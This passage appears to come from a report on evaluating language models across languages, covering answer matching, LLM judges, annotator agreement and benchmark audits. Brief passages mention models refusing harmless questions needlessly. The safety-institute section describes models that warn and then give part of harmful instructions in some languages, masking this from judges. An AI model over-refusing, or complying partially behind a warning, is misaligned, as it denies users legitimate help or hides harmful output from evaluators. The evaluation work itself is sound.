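Chat training is unlikely to have erased most of what Qwen knew. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute part of the difference to replies in the wrong format and needless refusals, for instance when a question was about someone under 18. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because the two versions were also trained differently.

### English or native-language instructions

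Arabov and Khaybullina tested instructions in Bashkir, Russian and English on the same task, which was to decide whether a Bashkir article was news or analysis. They used 100 articles and gave the models no examples, one, four or eight. These are the percentages of correct answers with none and with eight:

| Model | Examples | Bashkir instructions | Russian instructions | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
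| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 0 | 60 | 66 | 68 |
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 8 | 65 | 57 | 63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 52 | 51 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 44 | 54 | 53 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 53 | 51 | 48 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8 | 53 | 52 | 65 |

Without examples, the three models average 55% with Bashkir instructions and 56% with either of the other languages, while guessing gets about 50%. YandexGPT does best with English instructions when it has no examples and with Bashkir instructions when it has eight. On 100 articles, a score can easily be 10 points off by chance, and Arabov and Khaybullina did not test whether the differences between instruction languages were significant. They tested the effect of adding four or eight examples, and none of the 18 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

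Mistral had almost the same accuracy with Bashkir and Russian instructions, but its macro-F1, which averages how well a model recognises each label, was 0.36 with Bashkir and 0.48 with Russian. A model that always gives the same label gets about 0.34 here, so Mistral must have given nearly every article the same label when the instructions were in Bashkir.

These results do not support a general rule for or against English instructions. The models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow all three languages equally well. The best choice is probably the combination of instruction and question languages that people will use. A developer may well write a chatbot's hidden instructions in English while its users write in their own language. If the Kelmari health ministry plans a system like that, it should test English instructions with Kelmari questions. A second run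 with Kelmari instructions would show whether the instruction language matters.

### When a format failure looks like ignorance

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% (12 out of 250) on the English questions in Hupkes and Bogoychev's test, compared with an average of 26.9% across all 31 languages. Claude was told to give only a short answer, but in English it wrote long chains of reasoning, and the scoring program could not find the answer in them.

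The error also affected another result. Hupkes and Bogoychev subtract a model's score on local questions in English translation from its score on the same questions in the local language. The difference was 24.2 points for Claude and at most 6.4 for any other model. Taken at face value, this would mean that Claude could answer many questions in the local language but not in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed the problem and left Claude out of that analysis. The error would have been hard to notice from the average alone, because raising the English score from 4.8% to 45% would add only 1.3 points to an average of 31 languages.

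Claude Opus 4.1's zeros in Burmese question answering and inference are harder to explain, because it scored 71.6 in causal reasoning. There are at least four possible causes:

- **Table error.** The misplaced numbers for Claude Sonnet 4 become plausible if their order is summarisation, translation, question answering, sentiment, toxicity, causal reasoning and inference. Sonnet's zeros then fall on the same two tasks as those of Opus, which points to a fault in the test runs more than to a slip in the table.
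- **Refusal.** This is unlikely, because the reading passages are about subjects such as comets. Opus scored 45.7 on toxicity, where the insults give a model much more reason to refuse.
- **Normalisation.** The rescaled scores never fall below 0, so a zero could mean 25% correct answers or none. But a model that guessed at random would have beaten 25% in some of the eight runs, which would have lifted its average above 0.
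- **Format.** This is the likeliest cause, although the Burmese letters cannot be the whole problem, because causal reasoning uses them too. Claude may have explained its choice in the other two tasks and reached the 32-token limit before giving a letter.

Another possibility is that a run failed for technical reasons and was entered in the table as 0. Aung and colleagues do not explain the zeros, and only the raw replies could show the cause.

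The zeros matter to anyone choosing a model. Opus scored 45.1 overall, below the much smaller Gemma 3 27B at 48.1, even though Opus did better on four of the other five tasks.

Some open-weight models also have suspicious scores of 0. Qwen 3 30B scored 0 in causal reasoning, but the version that reasons before it answers scored 66.6. Both versions did well on the reading questions (69.0 and 76.3), so poor Burmese is an unlikely explanation. The 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION version of Llama scored 73.3 in reading and 0 in sentiment. It may have used the wrong word for the labels, or given every text the same label, which also produces a 0 when the labels are balanced.

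A team can catch most of these failures before it publishes:

1. Read at least 20 raw replies for every combination of model, task and language, with a native speaker present.
2. Count the replies that are unreadable, cut off or refusals, and publish these counts next to the accuracy.
3. Publish raw accuracy as well as any rescaled score.
4. Look into every score at or below the guessing rate, especially if the model does well on similar tasks.
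5. Run 100 to 200 items again with a second template and a longer reply limit. If the score jumps, the first template was at fault.

Suppose a model gets 48 of 120 four-option questions right and 12 wrong, and the scoring program cannot read the other 60 replies. The model's accuracy is 40% on all questions but 80% on the readable replies. The second figure may be too high, because models may give more rambling, unreadable replies to harder questions. The team should publish both figures and fix the answer format before ranking the model.

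### Matching short answers

Exact matching counts a reply as correct only if it is identical to an accepted answer, usually after a program has converted the text to lowercase and removed punctuation. It works well for letters and most numbers. Names and ordinary words cause more trouble, particularly in languages that add endings to nouns. Hupkes and Bogoychev describe the last two problems in this table, and the other examples are invented.

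| Problem | Answer key | Correct reply that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case ending | Өфө (Ufa, in Bashkir) | Өфөлә ("in Ufa") | Ask for the basic form of the word |
| Changed stem | Helsinki (in Finnish) | Helsingissä ("in Helsinki") | Add the inflected forms to the key |
| Two scripts | Београд (Belgrade, in Serbian) | Beograd | Convert both to one script |
| Digits | ၁၉၆၁ (in Burmese) | 1961 | Convert the digits |
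| Apostrophes | Oʻzbekiston (Uzbekistan) | O'zbekiston | Use one character before removing punctuation |
| Titles | Dick Schoof | Prime Minister Dick Schoof | Add the variants to the key |
| Politeness | 東京 (Tokyo) | 東京です ("It is Tokyo") | Remove the verb |

The Uzbek example shows how cleaning up text can damage it. Unicode classifies the first apostrophe as a letter and the second as punctuation, so a program that deletes punctuation removes only the second, and the two spellings still do not match.

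The answer key has to include every variant spelling of a foreign name, such as the two Burmese spellings of Beijing. The scoring program also has to convert any text in the old Zawgyi encoding to Unicode before comparing answers.

A looser method accepts any reply that contains the key. It would accept *Өфөлә*, which begins with *Өфө*, but not *Helsingissä*, where the stem changes. It would also wrongly accept "not Ufa but Kazan". Hupkes and Bogoychev tried this method and two measures of partial overlap, and found no new patterns. That is reassuring for their test of names, numbers and short phrases, but a team working on one heavily inflected language should still check whether the scoring method affects its results.

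Strict matching can create a score gap between two languages even when the model knows the answers equally well in both. If a model knows 60% of the answers in both English and Finnish, but 15% of its correct Finnish answers have a word ending that the program doesn't accept, its Finnish score will be 51%. A native speaker can estimate this loss by reading 100 replies that the program rejected.

### Letting a model judge open answers

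Exact matching doesn't work for scoring a letter, a summary or advice to a patient. Many researchers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the reply and a list of criteria and returns a score. This is fast and cheap, but a judge that is weak in the language may fail to detect bad writing.

Arabov and Khaybullina compared three open judge models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three native speakers of Bashkir. The speakers rated 100 texts written by six models for grammar, coherence and correctness of the language, on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.69 and 0.77. The Spearman correlation between the judges' and speakers' ratings was 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. For correctness it was only 0.16, which could be due to chance.

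The average scores show what went wrong:

| Author of the texts | Grammar: judges | Grammar: speakers | Correctness: judges | Correctness: speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.56 | 3.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.58 | 3.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 2.75 | 1.81 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
| GPT-2 base | 2.37 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| DistilGPT2 | 2.35 | 1.48 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.13 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.70 |

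The judges gave nearly every model a middling score. They rated GPT-2 base's Bashkir the most correct, while the speakers ranked it second to last. The judges also scored YandexGPT and Mistral almost the same in grammar, although the speakers saw a clear difference. The study covers only small judges, so larger ones may do better, and the speakers rated between 9 and 23 texts per model.

Evidence on stronger judges comes from *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a review of 33 papers from the main archive of language-technology research. OpenAI's GPT models served as judges in 26 of them. Agreement with people varied widely:

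- Dinh and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.95 between judges and expert graders for science exam answers in English and German.
- Sato and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.27 to 0.52 for translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.
- Watts and colleagues (2024) studied answers to open questions in ten Indian languages. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, was 0.49 when GPT-4 chose the better of two answers and 0.31 when it scored single answers. Agreement on single answers was especially low in Bengali and Odia.

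The tasks differ, so language alone does not explain these gaps. An exam answer is easier to judge than a translation because it is often either right or wrong. But within the Indian study, agreement depended on the language even though the task was the same.

Rankings of models were more reliable than individual scores. In the same study, rankings based on human and GPT-4 comparisons of pairs of answers had a Kendall correlation of 0.76, presumably because errors on single answers partly cancel out. However, errors don't cancel out if they always favour the same model. Besides favouring some positions, LLM judges are known to prefer long answers and answers they wrote themselves.

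Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known correct labels in at least one language, but often not in the language where the check was most needed. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for conversations in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers neither made such a comparison nor tested the judge's consistency, and three of them used judges in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The review recommends a human check on at least a small part of the data in every target language.

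The Kelmari plan already has native speakers comparing the models' replies to its 200 writing requests. Two speakers could independently compare the same 100 pairs of replies, and the ministry could then show a judge model each pair in both orders. If the judge agrees with the speakers about as often as they agree with each other, the ministry can use it for routine comparisons of later models. Otherwise the ministry should keep using people, which is affordable for a set of this size.

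### The safety institutes' joint test

Government institutes that test AI systems have tried LLM judges on a larger scale. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports on a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants wanted to develop a common method for testing safety in many languages and to learn how far an LLM judge could replace human reviewers.

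The test has 699 prompts in five categories. Jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules, accounts for 251 of them. There are 148 on privacy and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, partly by hand and partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. For some languages, the institutes had only partial translations.

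Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same two questions. When they disagreed with the judge, they recorded why, and their answer was used. If annotators saw the judge's verdict first, anchoring may have made them agree with it more often.

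Both models were usually somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, though their results were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. This was true even of Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of digital text. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking and strongest at protecting intellectual property.

Vij and colleagues conclude that the judge is promising for a first pass but that people are still needed for subtle cases. Some of the responses they describe would be difficult for any simple scoring rule:

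- In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. A judge that relies on the opening may take this for a refusal.
- In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models avoided a blunt "no", which would be impolite. A judge that looks for one may miss a real refusal.
- Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili produced more invented or meaningless text. Such a response is harmless, but only because the model failed to answer. The requirement that responses be relevant keeps it from counting as good behaviour, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for unclear cases.

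The translations also affected the results. English names left in a prompt made it a mix of languages, and references to Japanese media figures made little sense outside Japan. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. For judges, they suggest trying several models, wordings and instruction languages, and flagging borderline responses for human review.

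Most of the results come from a single run, and few people annotated each language. Annotators sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Some of the models' weakness against jailbreaking may also come from the prompt format. A chatbot normally receives its developer's rules separately from the user's message, but the institutes put both into one message, so it was less clear which instructions had priority.

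## Checking items and answer keys

Errors in the answer key produce wrong scores even when the scoring program works correctly. It is best to check items and keys with programs first, so that people don't spend time on faults a computer can find. Native speakers then answer the questions before seeing the key, because they can't answer independently once they have seen it.

| Step | Who does it | Main purpose |
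|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic screening | Programs and language models | Find technical faults and suspicious keys |
| 2. Blind answering | Two native speakers, working separately | Find wrong keys and ambiguous questions |
| 3. Rating | Two or three native speakers | Find unnatural wording and changes of meaning |
| 4. Adjudication | Another native speaker, with a subject expert if necessary | Settle disagreements, then repair or remove items |
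| 5. Sample audit | Native speakers who did not work on the benchmark | Estimate how many flaws remain |

### Automatic screening

A program can check that every item has all its parts, that no item appears twice, that the key refers to an existing option and that all the options differ. The last check is especially useful after translation. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Slovene version of an MMLU question in which "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became *Ni napačno, ni napačno*.

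Models' answers can also help identify wrong keys. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same option and that option differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then compared about 1,000 of these questions with authoritative sources. It found that the key was wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. The remaining cases were unclear, or neither the key nor the models' shared choice was correct. A flag is therefore a good reason to check an item, but not enough to justify changing its key.

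A simpler rule for small tests is to check every question that at most one model answers correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked such multiple-choice questions against the original exam papers. It found two wrong keys among 73 questions. The other questions with very low scores were hard, needed a picture or referred to an earlier question.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates item difficulty and test-taker ability together. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Land (2026) used this method in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to find wrong labels, some of which newer benchmarks had copied from older ones. A model that agrees with the wrong keys unusually often may have been trained on the test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used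 similar statistics to decide which items experts should read first, and found faulty mathematics questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. In some cases the fault was in the scoring program, which, for example, rejected "4.00" when the key was "4".

All these studies used English tests. Models' answers are weaker evidence in a language they handle badly. If most models are guessing, few will agree on any option, so a wrong key won't stand out. Models may also share a misunderstanding that no native speaker would have.

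### Language models as error finders

A language model can also mark the errors in an item. Thellmann and colleagues tested this on machine translations of five English benchmarks. For each of nine languages, including German, Estonian and Slovene, one professional marked every wrong or unnatural passage in 25 items. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program for assessing translations, did the same.

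Precision is the share of a model's marked passages that the professional also marked. Recall is the share of the professional's passages that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Two passages counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one.

| System | Recall, passages | F1, passages | F1, whole items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
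| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The last column measures only whether an item contains any error. The professionals marked an average of six passages per item, so most items probably had at least one error. If 90% did, a program that flagged every item would match GPT-5.2's score of 0.95.

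The passage scores are more informative, and by that measure GPT-5.2 missed more than half of what the professionals marked. Some of these misses are only differences in where a passage begins and ends, because GPT-5.2 marked fewer, longer passages.

Each language had only one professional, so nobody knows how well two would have agreed. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same summaries, and their F1 against each other was only 0.20, or 0.34 by a more lenient count. That was a different task, but it suggests that 0.55 may be closer to human performance than it looks. The differences between languages are uncertain for the same reason. GPT-5.2 scored 0.34 in French and 0.78 in Slovene, which could reflect a stricter French annotator as much as weaker performance in French.

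GPT-5.2 is no longer among the newest models, and later ones may find more errors. But in the Indian translation project of October 2026, native speakers found faults in more than a quarter of the items a judge model had accepted. A team can reasonably use a model to choose which items people read first. People should also read a random sample of the items the model didn't flag, to estimate how many errors it misses.

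### Answering without the key

In blind answering, two native speakers separately answer the item as the model will see it, without the key, as they did for Hupkes and Bogoychev's questions. They should be able to reply that no option is correct or that several are.

Approving a displayed key is easier than solving the item, because the reader only has to find a reason to accept the key. Among the errors Thellmann and colleagues list is a Danish mathematics problem in which Tim lives 3 km from school, while in the English version he lives 2 miles away. The Danish sentence reads normally, so a reviewer who sees an answer based on 2 miles may approve it without doing the sum. A reviewer who has to solve the problem will start from 3 km and get a different number.

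*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how strongly a displayed answer can influence people. In the experiment, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. The table gives the results for 200 excerpts, with GPT-4 as the language model.

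| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels chosen by all five | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 when the majority labels serve as the key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions made GPT-4 look much better, although its labels were the same in both cases. The suggestions also did not save time, perhaps because workers had to answer an extra question about them.

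*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, has a similar gap. When annotators labelled the texts independently, their majority agreed with a judge model in 79% of cases. They then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, with its label and reasons in front of them, which brought the share of labels they found acceptable to 97%. The paper warns against reading the 97% as independent agreement.

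*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) provides some evidence to the contrary. Two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. Hiding the labels lowered agreement only slightly and made the work about 50% slower, so the researchers went back to showing them. But 40 texts are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

All three studies involve judgement, and the influence is probably weaker when a question has one clear answer. Blind answering is still worth the extra time, because a wrong key affects every model's score.

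The rule for sending items to adjudication determines how much work follows. Suppose that 10 of 500 four-option items have a wrong key, and that each speaker answers 90% of questions correctly. If the speakers' mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the results will be about as follows:

| Rule | Wrong keys found | Sound items sent to adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| At least one answer differs from the key | 10 | 93 |
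| Both answers differ from the key | 9 | 5 |

The second rule saves a lot of work but misses more of the ambiguous questions, where one speaker may agree with the key and the other may disagree. The first rule is better for a team with enough time.

### Rating and adjudication

After answering, the speakers see the answer key and, for translated items, the original. They then give separate ratings for meaning, naturalness and sense in context, because an item can pass one and fail another. In an audit for *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), a set of Korean speech tests, annotators judged 92.1% of the items in one test answerable but only 83.6% natural.

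An average over all criteria can hide a low score on one of them. Aung and colleagues report 99.11% for the Burmese translations, which is the plain average of 17 figures, one for each combination of task and criterion. All six figures for summaries are 100%, but the reading questions score 93.33% for making sense in context, so 8 of the 120 items raised doubts with at least one of the three reviewers. These figures appear to be pass rates, which are weak evidence of how consistently the reviewers would recognise a bad item.

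Reviewers may also overlook faults that no criterion covers. The Burmese summary about the embassy in Havana contains a figure that is not in the article, yet the summaries apparently passed on every criterion. None of the criteria covered whether the article supported the summary. Reviewers could have reported the figure if they had been given a space for comments.

*SEATauBench* (2026) tests AI agents in South-East Asian languages. Unlike the Burmese reviewers, its reviewers separate minor issues, which leave the task unchanged, from major ones. They also name the type of error, such as a changed meaning or an untranslated term. The team can then fix the serious errors first and see which types recur.

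The adjudicator looks at every item on which the speakers disagreed with the key or with each other. It helps if the adjudicator sees both answers and the reasons for them, but not who gave them. The adjudicator can keep the item, correct the key, accept a second answer, rewrite the question or remove the item. A rewritten item goes back to blind answering, because the change may have introduced a new fault.

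Without a clear procedure, disagreements between annotators can go unsettled and be hidden in the released labels. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examines a benchmark in six languages. Two annotators labeled each item, and a third person was supposed to settle disagreements. For 10.6% of the prompts (16.5% in Arabic), the two disagreed and nobody settled the matter. In 98.7% of these cases, the released label was the first annotator's. When a third person did decide, the final label matched the second annotator's slightly more often than the first's (42.3% against 38.5%), so there was no good reason to prefer the first.

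### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they hardly read the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. To get pₑ, one multiplies the two reviewers' shares for each label and adds the products. A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance.

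Suppose that two reviewers check 100 items. They agree that 96 are sound, and each rejects two items that the other accepts.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: sound | 96 | 2 |
| First reviewer: flawed | 2 | 0 |

The reviewers agree on 96% of the items. Each judges 98% of them sound and 2% flawed, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02.

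Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

For two reviewers and simple labels, Dₒ is the share of items on which they differ, here 0.04. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ. With 196 "sound" and 4 "flawed" labels, Dₑ is 2 × 196 × 4 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.0394. Alpha is therefore also about −0.02. It is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of reviewers, with missing ratings and with scales such as 1 to 5.

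A negative value is informative, even though it seems absurd when reviewers agree on 96 items out of 100. The reviewers never agreed that an item was flawed, so there is no sign that they recognise the same flaws. But four rejections are too few to conclude that they can't.

Some researchers use measures that are less affected by such lopsided labels. One is prevalence-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2pₒ − 1. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports it as 0.853 for an agreement of 92.6%. Another is Gwet's AC1, which *CoSE-E* (2026), a speech benchmark, reports for annotators who each accepted between 97.5% and 99.8% of the questions. In the example above, prevalence-adjusted kappa is 0.92 and AC1 is 0.96, which suggest excellent agreement even though the reviewers did not agree on a single flaw.

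Because no single number is enough, a team should publish the table of counts. Verbal ratings of kappa can also mislead. On a common scale, quoted in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect" and one below 0 is "poor", but the scale doesn't account for how common each label is. Planting known faults, as with post-editors, tests more directly whether reviewers notice them.

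### What the Burmese kappas measure

The Burmese toxicity data has 400 items, half clean and half hate speech. Aung and colleagues report 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985. This kappa matches the agreement figure, because chance agreement is 0.5 with two equally common labels and (0.9925 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.985. The sentiment data has 600 items with three equally common labels, so chance agreement is one third and 96.5% agreement gives a kappa of 0.948.

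These kappas compare the original labels with the verified ones, not two people's independent labels, so they show only that verification changed 3 toxicity labels and 21 sentiment labels. Both would have been 1 if the speakers had approved everything without reading it.

Blind labelling of a sample would show whether other speakers agree with the key. *FilBench* (2025), a Filipino benchmark, comes closer to this. Three of its authors, all native speakers, labelled 150 items, and the team compared their majority answers with the key. They report strong agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two people.

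A similar test could help explain the low Burmese sentiment scores. If new speakers, like the best models, matched the key only about two thirds of the time, the problem would mainly be the labels or their definitions. If they matched it 95% of the time, the models would have a real weakness.

### Error or real disagreement

In toxicity detection, two careful speakers can understand a comment perfectly and still disagree about whether it is hateful, so different answers don't necessarily mean that somebody made a mistake, as they usually do in a mathematics problem. Forcing the speakers to agree would remove useful information about how people read the comment.

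The team can tell errors from real disagreements by asking both annotators for a short reason. An annotator who missed a negation or did not know a slang word made an error and can correct it. If both describe the same meaning but apply the label at different thresholds, the disagreement is real. The team can also give annotators some of the same comments again after a week or two. Someone who often changes their mind may be careless or may need clearer instructions. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of judge models, included simple attention checks and removed annotators who repeatedly failed them.

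The team should also check whether annotators' answers differ by dialect or age. Suppose a Kelmari word is a friendly joke on the coast and an insult in the highlands. If most annotators come from the coast, a majority vote would label it harmless. To check for such differences, the team should record each annotator's dialect and broad age group, provided that this does not identify anyone.

To preserve real disagreement, the team publishes every annotator's label next to the majority label. It can then score models in two ways:

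- **Clear cases only.** The main score uses comments on which, for example, at least eight of ten speakers agree. The team reports results for the contested comments separately.
- **Partial credit.** If seven of ten speakers call a comment hateful, a model gets 0.7 points for "hateful" and 0.3 for "clean". The highest possible score is then below 100%, so the team has to publish the maximum too.

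The first is easier to explain, better for ranking models, and keeps readers from mistaking human disagreement for a weakness of the model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that, across four labelling tasks and three models, the best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much the annotators disagreed among themselves.

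Showing annotators a suggested label is especially harmful here because it can hide differences of opinion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19.

### What a sample audit can establish

The first audit of a benchmark should come before its release. People who did not build the benchmark check a random sample of its items, and the team uses the result to estimate how many flaws remain in the rest. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend continuing to examine the benchmark after release.

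A benchmark can contain flawed items even if a random sample has none. If a share p of all items is flawed, the chance of finding no flaws in 100 random items is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a team that finds no flaws in the sample can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of all items are flawed. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items checked.

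If the auditors do find flaws, the result is a range:

| Items in the sample | Upper limit if none is flawed | Range if 5% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2–11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3–8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 3–7% |

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) used an audit of this size for language lessons in ten African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the lessons from dictionary entries. Native speakers checked 100 random examples per language, about 10% of each test set, on four criteria, including linguistic and cultural accuracy. Belay and colleagues considered the quality acceptable.

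Even if the speakers had found no flaws in the Yoruba sample, up to about 30 of the 999 Yoruba test examples could have been flawed. With five flaws in the sample, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 110. An audit like this can reveal a language in which generation failed badly, but it can't show that the Zulu examples, with two flaws in 100, are better than the Yoruba examples, with five, because chance could easily produce that difference. The other 90% of the examples also remain unread, so the test sets are still machine-made.

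The Korean speech audit was stricter. Four bilingual annotators who had not worked on the tests checked 360 items, two people per item, and an item counted as valid only if both approved it. In the test where 92.1% of the 178 sampled items were answerable, the true share of unanswerable items could be about 5% to 13%. Requiring two approvals probably counts some good items as flawed, but it reduces the chance that one inattentive annotator lets a flaw through.

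An estimate of the flaw rate has to use only randomly sampled items. Auditors often want to include items that look suspicious, which helps them find errors but inflates the estimate. *SEATauBench* separates the reviewers' random sample, whose size the team fixed beforehand, from extra items chosen for other reasons.

The Kelmari ministry could decide in advance to accept at most 5% flawed items. To show with 95% confidence that the questions meet this limit, it would need a sample of 59 items with no flaws, or 93 with no more than one. Coastal and highland speakers write separate questions, so each dialect needs its own sample. If a sample fails, native speakers would have to check all the questions in that dialect again, because correcting only the flaws found in the sample would leave the other items unchanged.

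## Comparing human-made and machine-made benchmarks

Careful checking takes time, and a team has to repeat it in every language. Machine-made benchmarks skip most of this work, so they can cover many more languages. *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025) used a language model to write reading questions about Wikipedia articles. For *Bridging the Gap* (2025), Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues instead paid people to translate parts of two English benchmarks, WinoGrande and MMLU, into eight African languages, including Amharic, Bambara and Shona. The translations total about a million words.

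| | MultiWikiQA | African translations |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 306 | 8 |
| Items per language | Up to about 5,000 | 4,362 |
| Items in total | 1,220,757 | About 35,000 |
| Cost | Research credits from Google's cloud service | About $40,000 |
| Human checks | Fluency ratings for some questions in 30 languages | For WinoGrande, one person corrected the translations and two more rated them |
| Flaws | Fewer than half of 250 Icelandic items were valid | At least one rater called 5.3% of the WinoGrande items "completely wrong" |

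The figures in the last row are not directly comparable because the African raters could also call a translation incorrect but understandable, and the 5.3% does not include those items.

### The case for machine-made benchmarks

Smart's program gives Gemini 1.5 Pro an article and prompts it to write 2 to 10 questions, each with a short answer copied exactly from the text. The program drops any question whose answer does not appear in the article. The model then rewords each question without seeing the article, so that other models can't find the answer just by matching words. The program stops at 5,000 items or when it runs out of articles.

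No human team has come close to this coverage. Even Belebele, a human-translated reading test, covers only 122 language variants. For many of the other languages, a machine-made test may be the only one available, and even a rough test can show that a model fails completely in that language.

More items also reduce random error. At a true accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 4 percentage points on 500 items to 1.3 on 5,000. The benchmark is quick to update, because anyone can run the question-generating program on a newer copy of Wikipedia and get questions less likely to be in a model's training data.

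Programs can also do some of the checking. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) examines five benchmarks machine-translated into 20 languages, using a search for structural damage, automatic quality scores and a language model that marks errors. Datasets with lower quality scores had a larger share of mistranslations, so the scores can help a team decide what to check first.

However, languages with small Wikipedias get fewer items. Smart's program ran out of articles in 101 languages and produced only 416 items in Kikuyu and 385 in Tigrinya. The 306 languages also include Gothic and Old English, which have no native speakers, and constructed languages such as Volapük.

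Smart recruited 156 people on social media to rate questions in 30 languages from one to three stars. Every language averaged more than two stars, even Bashkir and Faroese, which have fewer than a million native speakers, and Smart concludes that the questions are of good quality. But two stars meant that part of the question looked wrong, and Smart told raters to ignore whether the question could be answered. The survey therefore tested whether the questions sounded natural, but not whether they or their answer keys were correct.

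### Twelve Icelandic benchmarks

In Smart's survey, the Icelandic questions averaged about 2.68 stars out of 3. Ingimundarson and colleagues also considered whether the answers were correct and found fewer than half of the items valid.

Their audit, from March 2026, covers twelve benchmarks in use for Icelandic. They drew a random 10% of each one, or 250 items from the largest, for a total of 1,736. Three of the authors, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, gave each item one of three labels:

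- **OK:** valid.
- **F:** flawed, with errors in spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
- **IC:** incorrect, severely flawed, or clearly or poorly machine-translated.

Agreement values are Krippendorff's alpha, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The audit's text gives percentages mainly for the five machine-made benchmarks, so the other rows describe the main finding instead.

| Benchmark | Origin | Items checked | Agreement | Result |
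|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine-translated | 250 of 9,368 | 0.22 (0.12–0.32) | None valid |
| MMLU | Machine-translated | 28 of 277 | 0.31 (0.01–0.62) | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | Machine-translated | 112 of 1,116 | 0.39 (0.28–0.51) | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine-translated, names localised | 112 of 1,119 | 0.61 (0.50–0.72) | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
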